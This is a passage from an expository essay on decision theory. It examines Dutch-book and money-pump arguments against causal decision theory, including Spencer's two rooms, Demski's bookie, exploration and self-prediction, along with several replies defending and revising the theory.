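Like the two-stage book, the scheme pairs a conditional valuation beforehand with a counterfactual one at the moment of choice. Foresight would have kept the agent from buying the bet in the two-stage book, but here it hurts the buyer, who knows all the rules on Monday and pays because he can foresee what he will do on Tuesday.

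### Spencer's two rooms

Spencer (2021), in *An argument against causal decision theory*, uses a similar case to reach the same verdict without treating exploitation as proof of irrationality. He starts from the Frustrater, a problem he and Ian Wells published in 2019. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The boxes hold $100 between them. If a reliable predictor forecast that the agent would take one box, the other holds the full $100. If he forecast the envelope, each box holds $50. The counterfactual expectations of the two boxes must add to $100, so at least one is $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope.

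Now suppose the agent first chooses between two rooms. She gets $35 if she enters Room 1, and faces the Frustrater if she enters Room 2. A CDT agent knows that in Room 2 she would take a box, probably an empty one. If the predictor is almost perfect, she expects to get almost nothing there. In Spencer's example with a less reliable predictor, she expects to get $26, which is still less than $35. So she enters Room 1.

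This choice violates Spencer's Guaranteed Principle, that a rational agent always prefers a decision that guarantees one amount to a decision that forces a smaller one. Room 2 guarantees $40, in the sense that the agent knows one of its options would yield that amount. Room 1 forces $35, because nothing else is available there. Spencer reasons that extra options never make a decision worse for someone who can count on herself to choose well. He blames the disposition that makes Room 2 dangerous to the CDT agent, and does not blame her for entering Room 1 given what she would do in Room 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer similarly trace the buyer's loss to Tuesday's purchase and not to Monday's payment.

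Spencer doubts that a sure loss across several choices always means the agent made a mistake, and he adapts a case from Arif Ahmed to show why. An agent first chooses between an opaque box and that box plus $10. The box holds $50 if a reliable predictor forecast that she would leave the $10, and a $50 debt if he forecast that she would take it. She then has to bet on whether he was right. Betting that he was right wins $25 if he was and loses $75 if he wasn't. Betting that he was wrong wins $75 if he was and loses $25 if he wasn't. If she leaves the $10 and bets that he was wrong, she gains $25 for certain. A CDT agent may instead take the $10 and bet that he was right, which loses $15 for certain. Spencer considers both of her choices rational. The agent before the first choice and the agent after it are like two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each do what is best by their own estimates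 but together do badly.

He thinks this excuse does not apply in the case of the two rooms. If the agent thinks each box is equally likely to hold the $100, her counterfactual expectation is $50 for entering Room 2 and taking either box, and $40 for entering it and taking the envelope. Both before and after she enters, she ranks all these plans above the $35.

### Unpredictable buyers and coins

A causal decision theorist might deny that anyone can predict a CDT agent well enough to run these schemes. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any accuracy better than chance is enough. If the seller is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can replace the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). A seller who is right 55% of the time could use $2.10. Some box would look worth at least $1.05 to the buyer, but the box he bought would be worth 0.45 × $2.10, or about 95 cents. Most people are at least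 this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer were a deterministic program, a seller with its source code could predict it perfectly.

The buyer could make himself less predictable by tossing a coin, but CDT never gives him a positive reason to do so, because when two boxes have equal value, a coin toss is worth no more than picking one. If the seller adds a cent to B1, the buyer may no longer even be indifferent. In *Dicing with Death*, Ahmed's variant of Death in Damascus, the coin costs a small fee. An agent who gives each city a probability of 1/2 expects an even chance of survival with or without the coin, so it seems he should refuse to pay. The blog post *Dicing with death* objects that this reasoning stops too early, since the probabilities shift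 as soon as the agent leans towards one city. On Solomon's account, though, deliberation brings them back to 1/2, and even a free coin is then no better than either city.

A buyer who always randomizes when indifferent can still be exploited. The seller could watch him and empty both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing would then cause a loss, so a CDT agent would choose a box without tossing. A simpler rule, leaving both boxes empty if she predicts a toss, works less reliably because the buyer may suspect that she predicted one, conclude that both boxes are probably empty, and keep his dollar.

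### Choices that survive their own evidence

Other replies revise CDT. One common revision requires an act to be ratifiable, meaning that it still has the highest counterfactual expectation once the agent learns that he will perform it. Only two-boxing passes this test in Newcomb's problem, and no option passes it in the Adversarial Offer. A buyer who is sure that he will take B1 would rather have B2, and vice versa. If he is sure that he will buy nothing, he concludes that both boxes are probably full, so he would rather buy one.

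Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, accepts this result but denies that it counts against CDT. He thinks Oesterheld and Conitzer wrongly judge the options by the probabilities the buyer had before deliberating. On his view, an act should maximize expected utility at the time of choice, so the buyer should not settle on either box or on declining, but stay undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer has an even chance of picking a full box and makes a profit on average. Such a buyer has no reason to pay on Monday and does better than an EDT agent, who buys nothing.

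If the seller can foresee how the buyer's deliberation will end, even indecision is unstable. Schwarz says that declining is then intuitively better than buying, though he would understand someone who held that the rules of rationality don't settle the choice. On that second view, paying 20 cents is sensible for a buyer who expects to buy a box foolishly. The second view keeps CDT from recommending a loss, but it does not explain why declining is better. The proof that some box looks worth $1.50 applies to any single set of probabilities, including the buyer's at the end of deliberation. The preference for declining must therefore rest on something other than comparing counterfactual expectations.

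Stability helps CDT more in another of Ahmed's cases. Pressing a button costs an agent $1 if a predictor forecast that she would press it, and earns her $1 if he forecast that she would not. Afterwards she can take a bet that pays 50 cents if the forecast was right and costs $1.50 if it was wrong. If she presses and bets, she loses 50 cents whatever the forecast was. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz replies that not pressing is also a stable choice and is worth 50 cents to an agent who settles on it. CDT avoids the sure loss if it requires the best stable choice, but may not if it permits any stable choice.

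But a choice can be stable and still lose money. In a case by Gallow that Schwarz discusses, an agent takes one of three boxes arranged in a cycle, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next. An accurate predictor has put $0 in the box he expects her to end up with, $100 in the next one and a $100 debt in the one before. If she plans to swap, she can be confident that her present box holds the debt and the next one $0. If she plans to keep her box, she can be confident that it holds $0 and the next one $100. Either way, swapping seems to gain her $100 for $60, so she swaps and ends up $60 poorer. An agent who never swaps breaks even. Schwarz regards this case as more troubling than the Adversarial Offer. He defends CDT by arguing that, as in Newcomb's problem, the predictor treats CDT agents worse, here by putting the debt in the box that a swapper will take first.

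### Plans, doubt and caution

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a CDT agent who chooses a whole plan on Monday and carries it out on Tuesday. He can opt out, buy B1, buy B2, or refuse both boxes. Refusing both is 20 cents better than opting out whatever the boxes contain, so he will not pay to opt out on Monday. Planning ahead prevents the sure loss, but it cannot help with the original Adversarial Offer, where the agent makes only one choice.

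It is also hard to say when a plan begins. Suppose the agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans his brain on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On Thursday, a plan to one-box would still influence the prediction, so an agent who must follow the plan that was best at his first decision takes one box. Without the peppermint decision, his first decision would come after the scan, and he would take both boxes. And if his wife makes Monday's decision from their joint account, it is unclear whose plan should count. Spencer rejects the approach because he thinks an agent choosing a room has only the two rooms as options, not the later choices inside them.

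A more promising repair drops the assumption that the buyer has a single probability for each possibility. He might use one set of probabilities on which B1 is probably empty and another on which B2 is, and judge each act by whichever set makes it look worst. If each set gives its probably empty box a one-in-four chance of holding money, buying either box has a worst-case value of −$0.25, so he declines, which is worth $0. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since two-boxing yields $1,000 more under any probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer name this as one of the substantial changes that could rescue CDT. However, it violates a principle that some philosophers accept, that a rational agent should always take at least one side of a pair of complementary bets.

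Solomon's defense against Spencer also relies on caution, but it keeps single probabilities. He uses a theory by Lara Buchak in which an agent starts with the worst outcome of an act and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With r(p) = p², a cautious agent gives less weight to good outcomes than their probabilities would suggest. Suppose she gives probability 0.5 to a forecast of the envelope in the Frustrater and 0.25 to a forecast of each box. Each box is then worth

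50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25,

which is less than the $40 in the envelope. A risk-neutral CDT agent would value each box at $50. The cautious agent expects to take the envelope in Room 2, so she enters it and satisfies the Guaranteed Principle.

This answer depends on her beliefs. Solomon grants that if she were sure enough that the predictor forecast the envelope, she would prefer a box. The weakness is clear in the Adversarial Offer. With the same function and an even chance that each box is full, a purchase is worth −1 + 3 × 0.5² = −$0.25, so the buyer declines. But if he then becomes sure that he will decline, and the seller's errors are evenly spread, each box holds money with probability 0.875. A purchase is then worth about $1.30, so he again wants to buy. Solomon also admits that causal decision theorists who think this kind of caution is irrational need another answer to the two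 rooms, and suggests that Gerard Rothfus's version of CDT for whole plans may provide one.

### Predictors, losses and targets

| Scheme | Does it need a predictor? | Loss | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage book (2020) | No, only a gap for an act with positive probability | Sure | Any gap |
| Side bet in Damascus (2019) | Yes, in the example | Sure | Any gap in intention, but the bet can disturb the choice |
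| Adversarial Offer | Yes, one who does better than chance | Expected | The choice to buy |
| Adversarial Offer with opt-out | Yes, for Tuesday's boxes | Sure | The choice to buy, foreseen on Monday |

The difference in targets matters most when someone tries to repair CDT. The Adversarial Offer works because the gap gives a losing purchase the highest counterfactual expectation of any available act. Demski's bookie can also profit from a gap that doesn't change the agent's choice, as in the version of Newcomb's problem with the $1,000 bill.

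A buyer who judges each box by its worst-case value can decline the Adversarial Offer while still believing that his choice makes no difference to the prediction, so his counterfactual probabilities still don't match his conditional ones. Demski's bookie would need new prices for him, because he no longer values a bet by a single expectation. By contrast, a buyer whose counterfactuals let the prediction vary with his choice expects to lose 25 cents on either box, both before he decides and while he is deciding. He declines on Tuesday and has no reason to pay on Monday, and there is no gap between his counterfactual and conditional expectations for a bookie to exploit.

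## Whether an agent must be unsure what it will do

Demski's bookie does not need a predictor, but she has nothing to sell to an agent that is sure it will not perform the act. The argument assumes that P(a) is positive just before the choice, which keeps edt(a) defined and gives the bet a price.

Other definitions of conditional probability can supply a value for edt(a) when P(a) is zero. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) rejects the ratio formula, partly because the probability of a claim given itself should be 1 even if the claim has no probability of its own. Karl Popper's axioms treat conditional probabilities as basic, so an agent can condition on something it assigns probability zero. Jessica Taylor's proposal, which Demski took up in 2018, takes the limit of the act's conditional expectation as the act's probability approaches zero. In the Newcomb example, edt for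 one-boxing is $990,000 at every positive probability, so the limit is also $990,000, but that does not give the bookie a sale.

### Certainty as a way out

A defender of CDT can reply that a rational agent knows what it will do, because it knows its own expectations and decision rule and can work out which act ranks highest. That act then has probability 1 and every other act has probability 0. The Dutch-book argument now applies only to the chosen act, and a causal decision theorist can easily grant that the conditional and counterfactual expectations match there. For example, an agent certain to two-box thinks the opaque box is full with probability 0.01, so both of its expectations for two-boxing are $11,000. Its counterfactual expectation for one-boxing is only $10,000, but a bookie can't exploit this low value because the agent is certain it won't one-box.

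An agent cannot stay certain of its act in Death in Damascus, because being certain of either act makes the other look better. Demski describes a simpler offer with the same effect, a prize of $100 minus the degree to which the agent expected the act it then performs. Whichever act the agent expects, it does better by performing another.

Certainty can also help defend a choice that looks bad. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* discusses a bet, devised by Arif Ahmed, in which an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything it does. The agent can raise its arm or keep it down, and its winnings depend on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, ruled out raising it.

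| Act | Past ruled out raising the arm | Past did not rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | +$1 | −$10 |

Since the past ruled out raising the arm exactly when the arm stays down, edt is −$1 for raising it and +$1 for keeping it down. Let p be the agent's probability that the past ruled out raising it. If the agent's counterfactuals hold the past fixed, cdt is 11p − 1 for raising the arm and 11p − 10 for keeping it down. CDT therefore recommends raising it, by $9, whatever p is. The gap between cdt and edt for raising the arm is 11p, which is zero if the agent is certain that it will raise the arm. The bookie cannot exploit such an agent, but the agent has still chosen a certain loss of $1 in a game where everyone who keeps the arm down wins $1.

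Kment agrees with Ahmed that the agent should keep its arm down. He proposes that an agent use EDT on the assumption that facts outside its influence determine its act, use CDT on the assumption that they don't, and average the results, weighted by how likely it thinks each assumption is. His proposal depends on whether the agent thinks such facts determine its act, not on whether it knows which act they determine.

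### Bets on acts of probability zero

Demski gets a weaker result for acts of probability zero by reversing the payments. The bookie pays the agent a little to accept a bet, then charges it to cancel the bet during the decision. Take the agent that is certain to two-box, with a cdt of $10,000 for one-boxing, and fill in its edt as $990,000. The bookie gives it one cent to accept a bet that pays

(U − 20,000) / 1,000

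if it one-boxes. The agent accepts, because it is sure that the bet is void. During the decision she offers to cancel the bet for $5. By the agent's counterfactual expectations, the bet would lose it $10 if it one-boxed. So it ranks one-boxing and paying to cancel above one-boxing and keeping the bet.

An agent that one-boxed and paid to cancel would be $4.99 poorer than if it had one-boxed without meeting the bookie. CDT instead recommends taking both boxes and keeping the void bet, which leaves the agent a cent richer and the bookie a cent poorer. The bookie makes money only if the agent does what it was certain it would not do, so this is not a Dutch book. Demski still considers the result moderately damning, because CDT ranks one-boxing and losing money to the bookie above simply one-boxing.

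The ranking alone proves less than this suggests. For one cent, an agent with no gap would also accept a bad bet on an act it was sure not to perform, and it would also rank cancelling the bet above keeping it. The agent with the gap differs because it would pay to cancel a bet that it valued at +$970 on the condition that it one-boxed.

### Reasons for doubt

Demski thinks that realistic agents are mostly unsure what they will do, and he considers several reasons why. One is that an agent may explore, performing every available act with some small probability, which lets it find out what each act leads to. Demski had often relied on this reason, but by 2020 he liked it less.

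A weaker requirement is the "chicken rule", under which an agent performs any act that it can prove it will not perform. If such an agent proved that it would not take one box, it would take one box, making the proof's conclusion false. A sound logic proves nothing false, so the agent can never find such a proof. If it also reserves probability zero for claims that it has refuted, every act keeps a positive probability. But the rule sets no minimum for that probability, and the bookie's profit shrinks along with it. A stricter version, under which the agent performs any act whose probability falls below some fixed ε, produces exploration.

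An agent may also be unsure what it will do because its reasoning is limited. Even a deterministic agent may be unsure of its act, just as a person is unsure what 17 × 24 is before multiplying. In logical induction, the theory of bounded reasoning that Demski uses, a reasoner typically does not know its own probabilities exactly, so it may be unable to tell in advance which act will have the highest expectation.

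Demski's remaining reason applies even if no follower of CDT is unsure what it will do. Academic philosophers treat a decision theory as a standard for judging choices, not as a program the agent runs. Such a standard should also give good advice to agents that explore, or that usually follow some other rule. If CDT recommends that one of these agents sell the bet back at a loss, Demski counts that against CDT, even if a perfect follower of CDT would never need the advice.

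Causal decision theorists already argue this way. In the smoking lesion, one of their standard cases, a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, so smoking is a sign of cancer but does not cause it. It is hard to see how an agent that chose purely by CDT or EDT could be in that situation, because the lesion would have to influence its choice through something other than its decision theory. Nate Soares has argued against judging a theory by situations that its followers would never reach. A causal decision theorist who agreed with him could dismiss Demski's exploring agents, but would have trouble using the smoking lesion against EDT.

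### Intentions and slips

In a comment on Demski's 2020 argument, Alex Mennen objected that the uncertainty created by exploration is the wrong kind for a Dutch book. An exploring agent controls only the act it intends. If it intends to two-box and sell the bet, it sells when it two-boxes, and the bet is void then anyway. The bet has value only when exploration makes the agent one-box, and Mennen argued that the agent has not chosen to sell in those cases.

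Suppose the agent intends to two-box but slips into one-boxing 1% of the time, and the predictor foresees slips as well as choices. The agent's probability for a full box is 0.0198, so its counterfactual expectation for one-boxing is $19,800. At a thousandth of full stakes, the bet on one-boxing is worth $9.70 to the agent before the decision. The bookie sells it for $5 and offers $2.50 to buy it back.

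| What happens | Probability | Agent's average result on the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Two boxes as intended, bet sold | 0.99 | −$2.50 |
| One box by a slip, bet kept | 0.01 | +$965.20 |

On average the agent gains $7.18 from the bookie. The table assumes that the agent can decide in advance what happens to the bet if it slips. Mennen argued that the agent would keep the bet after a slip, because its cdt for one-boxing describes what would happen if it chose to take one box, not what would happen if it slipped. If the agent instead had an equal chance of keeping or selling the bet after a slip, it would still gain $2.34 on average.

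Another commenter made a similar point with seizures. Suppose pressing a button costs an agent $10, so it never presses deliberately. But it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a seizure that does $1,000 of harm and makes it press. Every press is then the result of a seizure, so edt for pressing is −$1,010. An intervention that pressed the button would leave the chance of a seizure unchanged, so cdt is −$11. The bet on pressing is in effect seizure insurance, which pays the agent $999 if it has a seizure and presses, and is worth about $1 beforehand. If the agent decides not to press and sells the policy for 25 cents, it may still have the seizure. The commenter doubted that an agent that distinguished its choice from its bodily movement would sell, and suggested counting only the decision process's output as the act and treating seizures as part of the environment.

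Demski accepted that the exploring agent avoids the Dutch book. He replied that CDT still recommends selling the bet, which would complete the Dutch book, because it ranks selling above keeping for every act. That reply depends on CDT ranking acts. If the agent can choose only its intentions, a causal decision theorist can rank those instead. An intention to two-box carries a 1% chance of slipping, so the bet is worth $9.70 both before and during the decision, and CDT recommends keeping it. Mennen's objection therefore succeeds when the agent does not control its exploration, but it does not help an agent that is unsure which act it will intend.

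Mennen also considered an agent that is unsure only because it expects news before it chooses. The news may change cdt(a), while the number in the bookie's contract stays the same. In the version of Newcomb's problem with the $1,000 bill, where CDT recommends one-boxing, suppose that the agent buys the usual bet and then news raises its probability that the box is full from 0.108 to 0.5. The bet is now worth $392 to the agent if it one-boxes, so it will not sell for $25. The bookie could instead write the contract in terms of the value of cdt(a) after the news. But if the agent knows that it will then be certain of its act, and that its two expectations for that act will match, it will pay nothing for the bet. Demski's Dutch book therefore works only against an agent that is still unsure when no more news is due.

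### When the gap closes without a bookie

The two expectations sometimes match for reasons that have nothing to do with betting. Let c range over the possible settings of everything that directly influences the act, apart from pure chance. Then, as long as every setting leaves the act possible,

P(s | a) = Σ P(c | a) · P(s | a, c)

P(s | do(a)) = Σ P(c) · P(s | a, c).

The conditional and counterfactual expectations differ only in the weight they give each c. Conditioning on an act revises the agent's beliefs about what led to it, while intervening does not. The two expectations are equal if P(c | a) = P(c) for every c.

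Independent randomization makes the counterfactual and conditional expectations equal. Suppose an agent chooses its boxes by tossing a coin whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee. Taking one box then gives no evidence about the prediction, so both expectations for one-boxing are $1,000,000 times the probability that the box is full. This is a problem for anyone who relies on exploration to give the act a positive probability. If exploration is independent of the rest of the world and is the only reason the agent would ever perform the act, it also removes the gap the bookie wanted to exploit. The slips in the example above left a gap only because the predictor could foresee them.

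The gap also closes if the agent already knows c, since the act then gives it no further evidence about its causes. Suppose an agent knows that it has a disposition to two-box, that it slips at random 1% of the time, and that the predictor reads only the disposition, with 99% accuracy. The box is full with probability 0.01 whichever act the agent performs. One-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000 by either method, so an EDT agent takes both boxes. Demski concludes more generally that an EDT agent can treat a prediction as correlated with its act only if the predictor has information about the act that the agent lacks.

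An unknown cause can make counterfactual and conditional expectations differ even when nobody is making predictions. In one of Demski's examples, an absent-minded football fan has forgotten which team he supports, but knows that when he buys team merchandise on impulse, he nearly always buys the right team's. Suppose a shop has mugs for four teams, the right mug is worth $10 to him and a wrong one −$10, and he picks the right one 95% of the time. His conditional expectation for buying any particular mug is 0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $10 = $9. His counterfactual expectation is 0.25 × $10 − 0.75 × $10 = −$5, because an intervention removes the link between his forgotten loyalty and his choice. Under CDT, he should leave without a mug. Demski concludes that CDT ignores useful evidence here, while EDT goes wrong in other cases by treating evidence as influence.

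If a deterministic agent knew every cause of its act, it would know the act. Every other act would then have probability zero, and its counterfactual and conditional expectations would be equal only for the act it performs. For them to match for several acts at once, the agent must know the causes and its choice must still be partly random. Demski's 2018 argument for matching expectations assumed that the agent knew the probabilities with which it would choose, that every act had some minimum probability, and that nothing else influenced the act. He called the last assumption the shakiest. A commenter challenged it with two copies of a deterministic agent that are far apart and have the same information. Their acts are perfectly correlated, but neither can cause the other. Demski answered that he meant logical dependence, on which an agent should regard itself as controlling its perfect copy.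 If dependence meant physical causation, the two expectations would still differ in this case.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, had argued for EDT more directly in *EDT vs CDT* (2018). Demski described his own Dutch book as a way to formalize Christiano's "simple argument", which is that an agent that performs an act will find itself in one of the cases where it performs that act, and never in one where an intervention has cut the act off from its causes. So when it chooses an act, it should consult what it expects given that act. A two-boxer accepts this forecast but denies that it is a reason to act, so showing that two-boxers face a sure loss might strengthen the argument. Christiano also described CDT as the special case of EDT in which the act is independent of the other things the agent cares about, and independent randomization produces exactly that case. In *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018),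 he acknowledged that EDT can require an agent to condition on something impossible, an important argument for CDT that he had left out.

### Odds on one's own choice

Some philosophers deny that a person can have a probability for an act while deciding whether to perform it. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd for a person to have probabilities for things under his own control, but Hájek replies that he doesn't find it absurd.

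Hájek points out that a deliberating person is uncertain what she will do, and that probability is our best theory of uncertainty. A diner still choosing her wine can judge that she is more likely to order red than red followed by port, and much more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol. Someone weighing two job offers may become more likely to accept one when the dean raises the salary by $10,000. The slogan also conflicts with the usual rule for revising beliefs, because the probability of the act would vanish when deliberation began and reappear when it ended, without new evidence to explain either change.

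Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common and harmless. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, but she found new evidence over lunch and has not yet arrived at a new figure. Reporting her confidence as 75% would be misleading. Liu and Price regard deliberation as an update of this kind, about what one will do. They grant that a deliberator can have credences in her own acts if "credence" is defined broadly enough, and they think the dispute is partly about words. They also argue that James Joyce, who rejects Levi's slogan, agrees with its defenders more than his terminology suggests.

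The part of the dispute most relevant to Demski's Dutch-book argument concerns betting. As Wlodek Rabinowicz explains in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Spohn and Levi argued that if probabilities are tied to betting rates, a rate on one's own option makes no sense. For example, a diner who hardly cares which wine she has will pay almost $10 for a ticket that pays $10 if she orders red, and then order red. Her price doesn't measure how likely she thought she was to order red, because she can make sure the ticket pays. Joyce replied that Levi relied on a flawed model of how to measure belief. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defended the thesis against Rabinowicz's criticisms.

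Joyce's reply can defend a deliberator's beliefs about her own acts without helping the bookie, who needs the agent to pay a price based on P(a). Lowering the stakes helps the bookie more. If the ticket paid one cent, a diner who cared about her wine would order the same wine she would have without the bet, and the price she would pay could again reflect how likely she thought she was to order red. The bookie can also sell the bet earlier, since defenders of Levi's slogan accept that people can have probabilities for their future acts before they start deliberating.

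Levi and Spohn also argued that an agent's probabilities for its own acts are useless in making a choice. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes a reply conceding that nobody should reason "I am likely to do this, so I should", but maintaining that the probabilities are harmless as long as they don't affect any act's expected utility. That condition is difficult to meet when a predictor is involved. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's probability of one-boxing affects its probability for a full box, and so both of its counterfactual expectations. Without a probability for one-boxing, the agent could say only that the chance of a full box is between 0.01 and 0.99. Under CDT it should still take both boxes, because doing so is $1,000 better whatever that chance is. In Death in Damascus, however, CDT could not rank the acts without such probabilities, because the ranking depends on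 where the man thinks he is likely to go. A causal decision theorist can therefore use Levi's slogan to justify refusing the bookie's bets, but only by giving up probabilities that CDT sometimes needs.

### Small losses and repeated choices

Even when the bookie can sell her bet, she earns little if the act is rare. Logical induction's standard allows such small losses, as long as no bookie with an efficiently computable strategy can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount.

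This standard concerns the bookie's total over a long series of decisions. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, and the bookie bets at a thousandth of full stakes so that her bets do not affect the choice. She can win at most $980 × x(1 − x) in a round, where x is the probability of one-boxing in that round.

| Probability of one-boxing in round n | Limit on the bookie's total winnings |
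|---|---|
| 0.1 in every round | $88.20 per round, growing forever |
| 1/n | About $12,500 after a million rounds, growing forever |
| 1/n² | About $551 in all |

An agent whose probability of one-boxing falls like 1/n² can keep a gap between its counterfactual and conditional expectations forever and still meet the standard. Demski proposed that the two expectations should converge for any efficiently computable sequence of acts whose probabilities stay above some fixed positive number, as in the top row. He suspected that a stronger result holds whenever the probabilities sum to infinity, which would also cover the middle row.

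He also conjectured that a large gap gives an agent a reason to keep trying the act. If an agent's cdt for one-boxing is $10,000 and its edt is $990,000, it has a lot to gain from finding out whether the higher figure is the right one to act on. A farsighted agent that expects no lasting harm from the experiment should one-box often enough to find out, and its expectations should then converge. This assumes that finding a million dollars would count against the lower figure, which a two-boxer would dispute on the grounds that the box had been full all along.

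Some agents have good reason not to experiment. Demski imagines red doors, some of which may conceal monsters that would destroy the universe, and the only way to find out is to open one. If an agent never opens them, its counterfactual and conditional expectations for opening a door may differ indefinitely. Demski calls such a belief "potentially rational but never defensible". But he grants that the agent has little motive to correct its counterfactual expectation, since its conditional expectation for an act it has never tried may be no better informed.

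## Whether the bets leave the decision unchanged

An agent that is unsure what it will do may still escape the two-stage book if owning the bet changes what it does. Demski values the bet at P(a) · |cdt(a) − edt(a)|, where P(a) is the probability of the act before anyone mentions a bet. A commenter on the 2020 argument objected that the agent should use P(a | do(buy)), the probability that it would perform a if it bought the bet. Buying could change the agent's expected utilities and therefore its probabilities, and the agent might then no longer want to sell. On this view, the argument limits how far the two expectations can differ but does not show that they must match.

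This can happen in the altered version of Newcomb's problem, where an agent that takes both boxes loses $1,000 instead of gaining it. CDT recommends one-boxing in this version, unlike in the original. The agent pays $50 for a bet that pays (U − 108,000) / 1,000 if it takes one box. Suppose that buying the bet raises its probability of one-boxing from 0.10 to 0.15, and that it trusts the predictor to have foreseen this. Its probability for a full box rises from 0.108 to 0.157, and its cdt for one-boxing rises to $157,000. The bet's payoff formula still subtracts 108,000, so the bet is now worth $49 to the agent if it one-boxes, and it turns down the bookie's $25.

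The bookie can protect herself by writing a different number in the contract. If she writes 300,000, the bet is worth 0.1 × $690 = $69 before the decision, so the agent still pays $50. The agent will then sell the bet for $25 as long as its cdt for one-boxing stays below $325,000, so its probability of one-boxing can rise to 32%. If the bookie can foresee what cdt(a) will be after the purchase, she can write that value into the contract and profit from whatever gap remains. The objection therefore holds only for an agent whose gap would close because it bought the bet, or whose probability for the act would fall to zero.

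### Betting on one's own act

Demski accepted that his argument assumes the agent does not expect buying the bet to influence its later decision. He thought this plausible partly because the bet has a counterfactual value of zero at the moment of choice, so a CDT agent has no reason to change its plans because of it. But the bet has this value only if cdt(a) still matches the number in the contract. The bet favors no act as long as the agent's probabilities stay the same, but if something else changes them, the bet may start to favor an act and change them further.

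His other defense is that Dutch-book arguments always treat the bets as independent of everything else. He argued that someone who accepts such arguments in general but rejects this one has to name a principle that rules out his scenario, and he saw nothing in it that violates causality or rationality. People can bet on an election in which they also vote, and he thought his own bets were no stranger. But the comparison is weak, because one vote hardly affects an election, while an agent has far more control over its own act.

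*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* uses an example to show why control matters. A person slightly prefers one act to another, but would switch if a bet on the second act added a gain of more than 4. A ticket that costs 10 and pays 15 adds 5, so he will probably buy it and switch. A ticket that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds but adds only 2, so he doesn't buy it. His willingness to bet therefore depends on the size of the gain, not the odds, and offering him the larger ticket raises the probability it was meant to measure.

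Rabinowicz concludes only that betting prices do not always reveal people's probabilities for their own acts, not that people lack such probabilities. He considers a bet that a person forgets as soon as he has bought it, which gives him no extra motive to act. Forgetting could keep Demski's first bet from affecting the decision, since the agent buys it beforehand. But the bookie has to remind the agent of the bet when she offers to buy it back, and by then the agent is deciding what to do. Rabinowicz also describes a commitment to either buy or sell a bet at a fixed price, made without knowing which the other party will demand. A cautious agent accepts only if the price matches its probability for the act, and the commitment gives it no motive to perform or avoid the act. That would measure P(a), but the bookie also needs the agent to own a particular bet.

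Demski also compared the agent to an imp that sits on its shoulder and predicts its acts without influencing them. He suggested that if the usual betting arguments apply to the imp's probabilities, they should apply to the agent's too. A commenter answered that the imp never makes the decision, so the offer to buy back its bet never comes up. Demski agreed and said he meant the imp only as an aid to intuition. The comparison gives some support to the first stage of the Dutch book, where the agent prices a forecast, but none to the assumption that an agent can own the bet and decide as if it didn't.

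### How small the stakes must be

Demski's practical answer is to keep the bet smaller than the margin between the two acts. In the original Newcomb's problem, let m be the amount in the transparent box, which is also CDT's margin in favor of two-boxing. At a fraction k of full stakes, the bet on one-boxing pays at most 892,000k dollars. If the bookie keeps this below m, the bet cannot make one-boxing look better than two-boxing, whatever the agent comes to believe. Since her sure profit is always less than 88,200k dollars,

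sure profit < 88,200 × m / 892,000 ≈ 0.099m.

| Amount in the transparent box | Largest safe fraction of full stakes | Limit on the sure profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1/892 | $98.88 |
| $10 | 1/89,200 | $0.99 |
| $0.01 | 1/89,200,000 | A tenth of a cent |
| $0 | None | None |

A near tie therefore leaves the bookie with a tiny but sure profit. If the transparent box is empty, the acts are exactly tied and no stake is safe on this test, as Demski acknowledged. Even then, the offer to buy the bet back provides some protection. At a thousandth of full stakes, the agent would still rather sell for $25 until its probability of one-boxing rises from 10% to about 12.6%. Beyond that point, the agent does best by its own estimate if it keeps the bet and takes one box. This makes it more confident that it will one-box, which raises the bet's value further.

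Some exact ties are harmless. In Death in Damascus, deliberation brings the man's probabilities back to 1/2 even if he holds a small bet on staying, and at that point the bet is worth nothing. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski also suggested balancing the bets so that together they favor no act. The bookie could do this in Damascus by selling equal bets on both cities.

### The cosmic-ray case

A large bet can also destroy the evidence that created the gap. In the cosmic-ray case, which a commenter raised against the 2019 argument, an agent can go left, which is worth 0, or right, which is worth −10. It almost never chooses to go right, but a cosmic ray could disrupt its workings and send it that way, at a further cost of 1,000. Demski suggested a probability of one in a million for a ray and one in a billion for going right through exploration. Given that the agent goes right, the probability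 that a ray has struck is then

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.000000001) ≈ 0.999.

So edt for going right is about −1,009. Its cdt is about −10, because choosing to go right would not attract a ray.

The commenter tried Demski's 2019 scheme on this gap. The bookie charges 1 for a bet that pays 12 if the agent goes right and no ray strikes. Going right with the bet is worth about −10 − 1 + 12 = +1, which beats going left. The agent now goes right for the money, so going right is no longer evidence of a ray, and the probability of a ray given that the agent goes right falls from 0.999 to about one in a million. The bookie planned to cancel the bet cheaply once the agent believed that a ray had struck, but the agent expects to collect 12 and has no reason to give the bet up.

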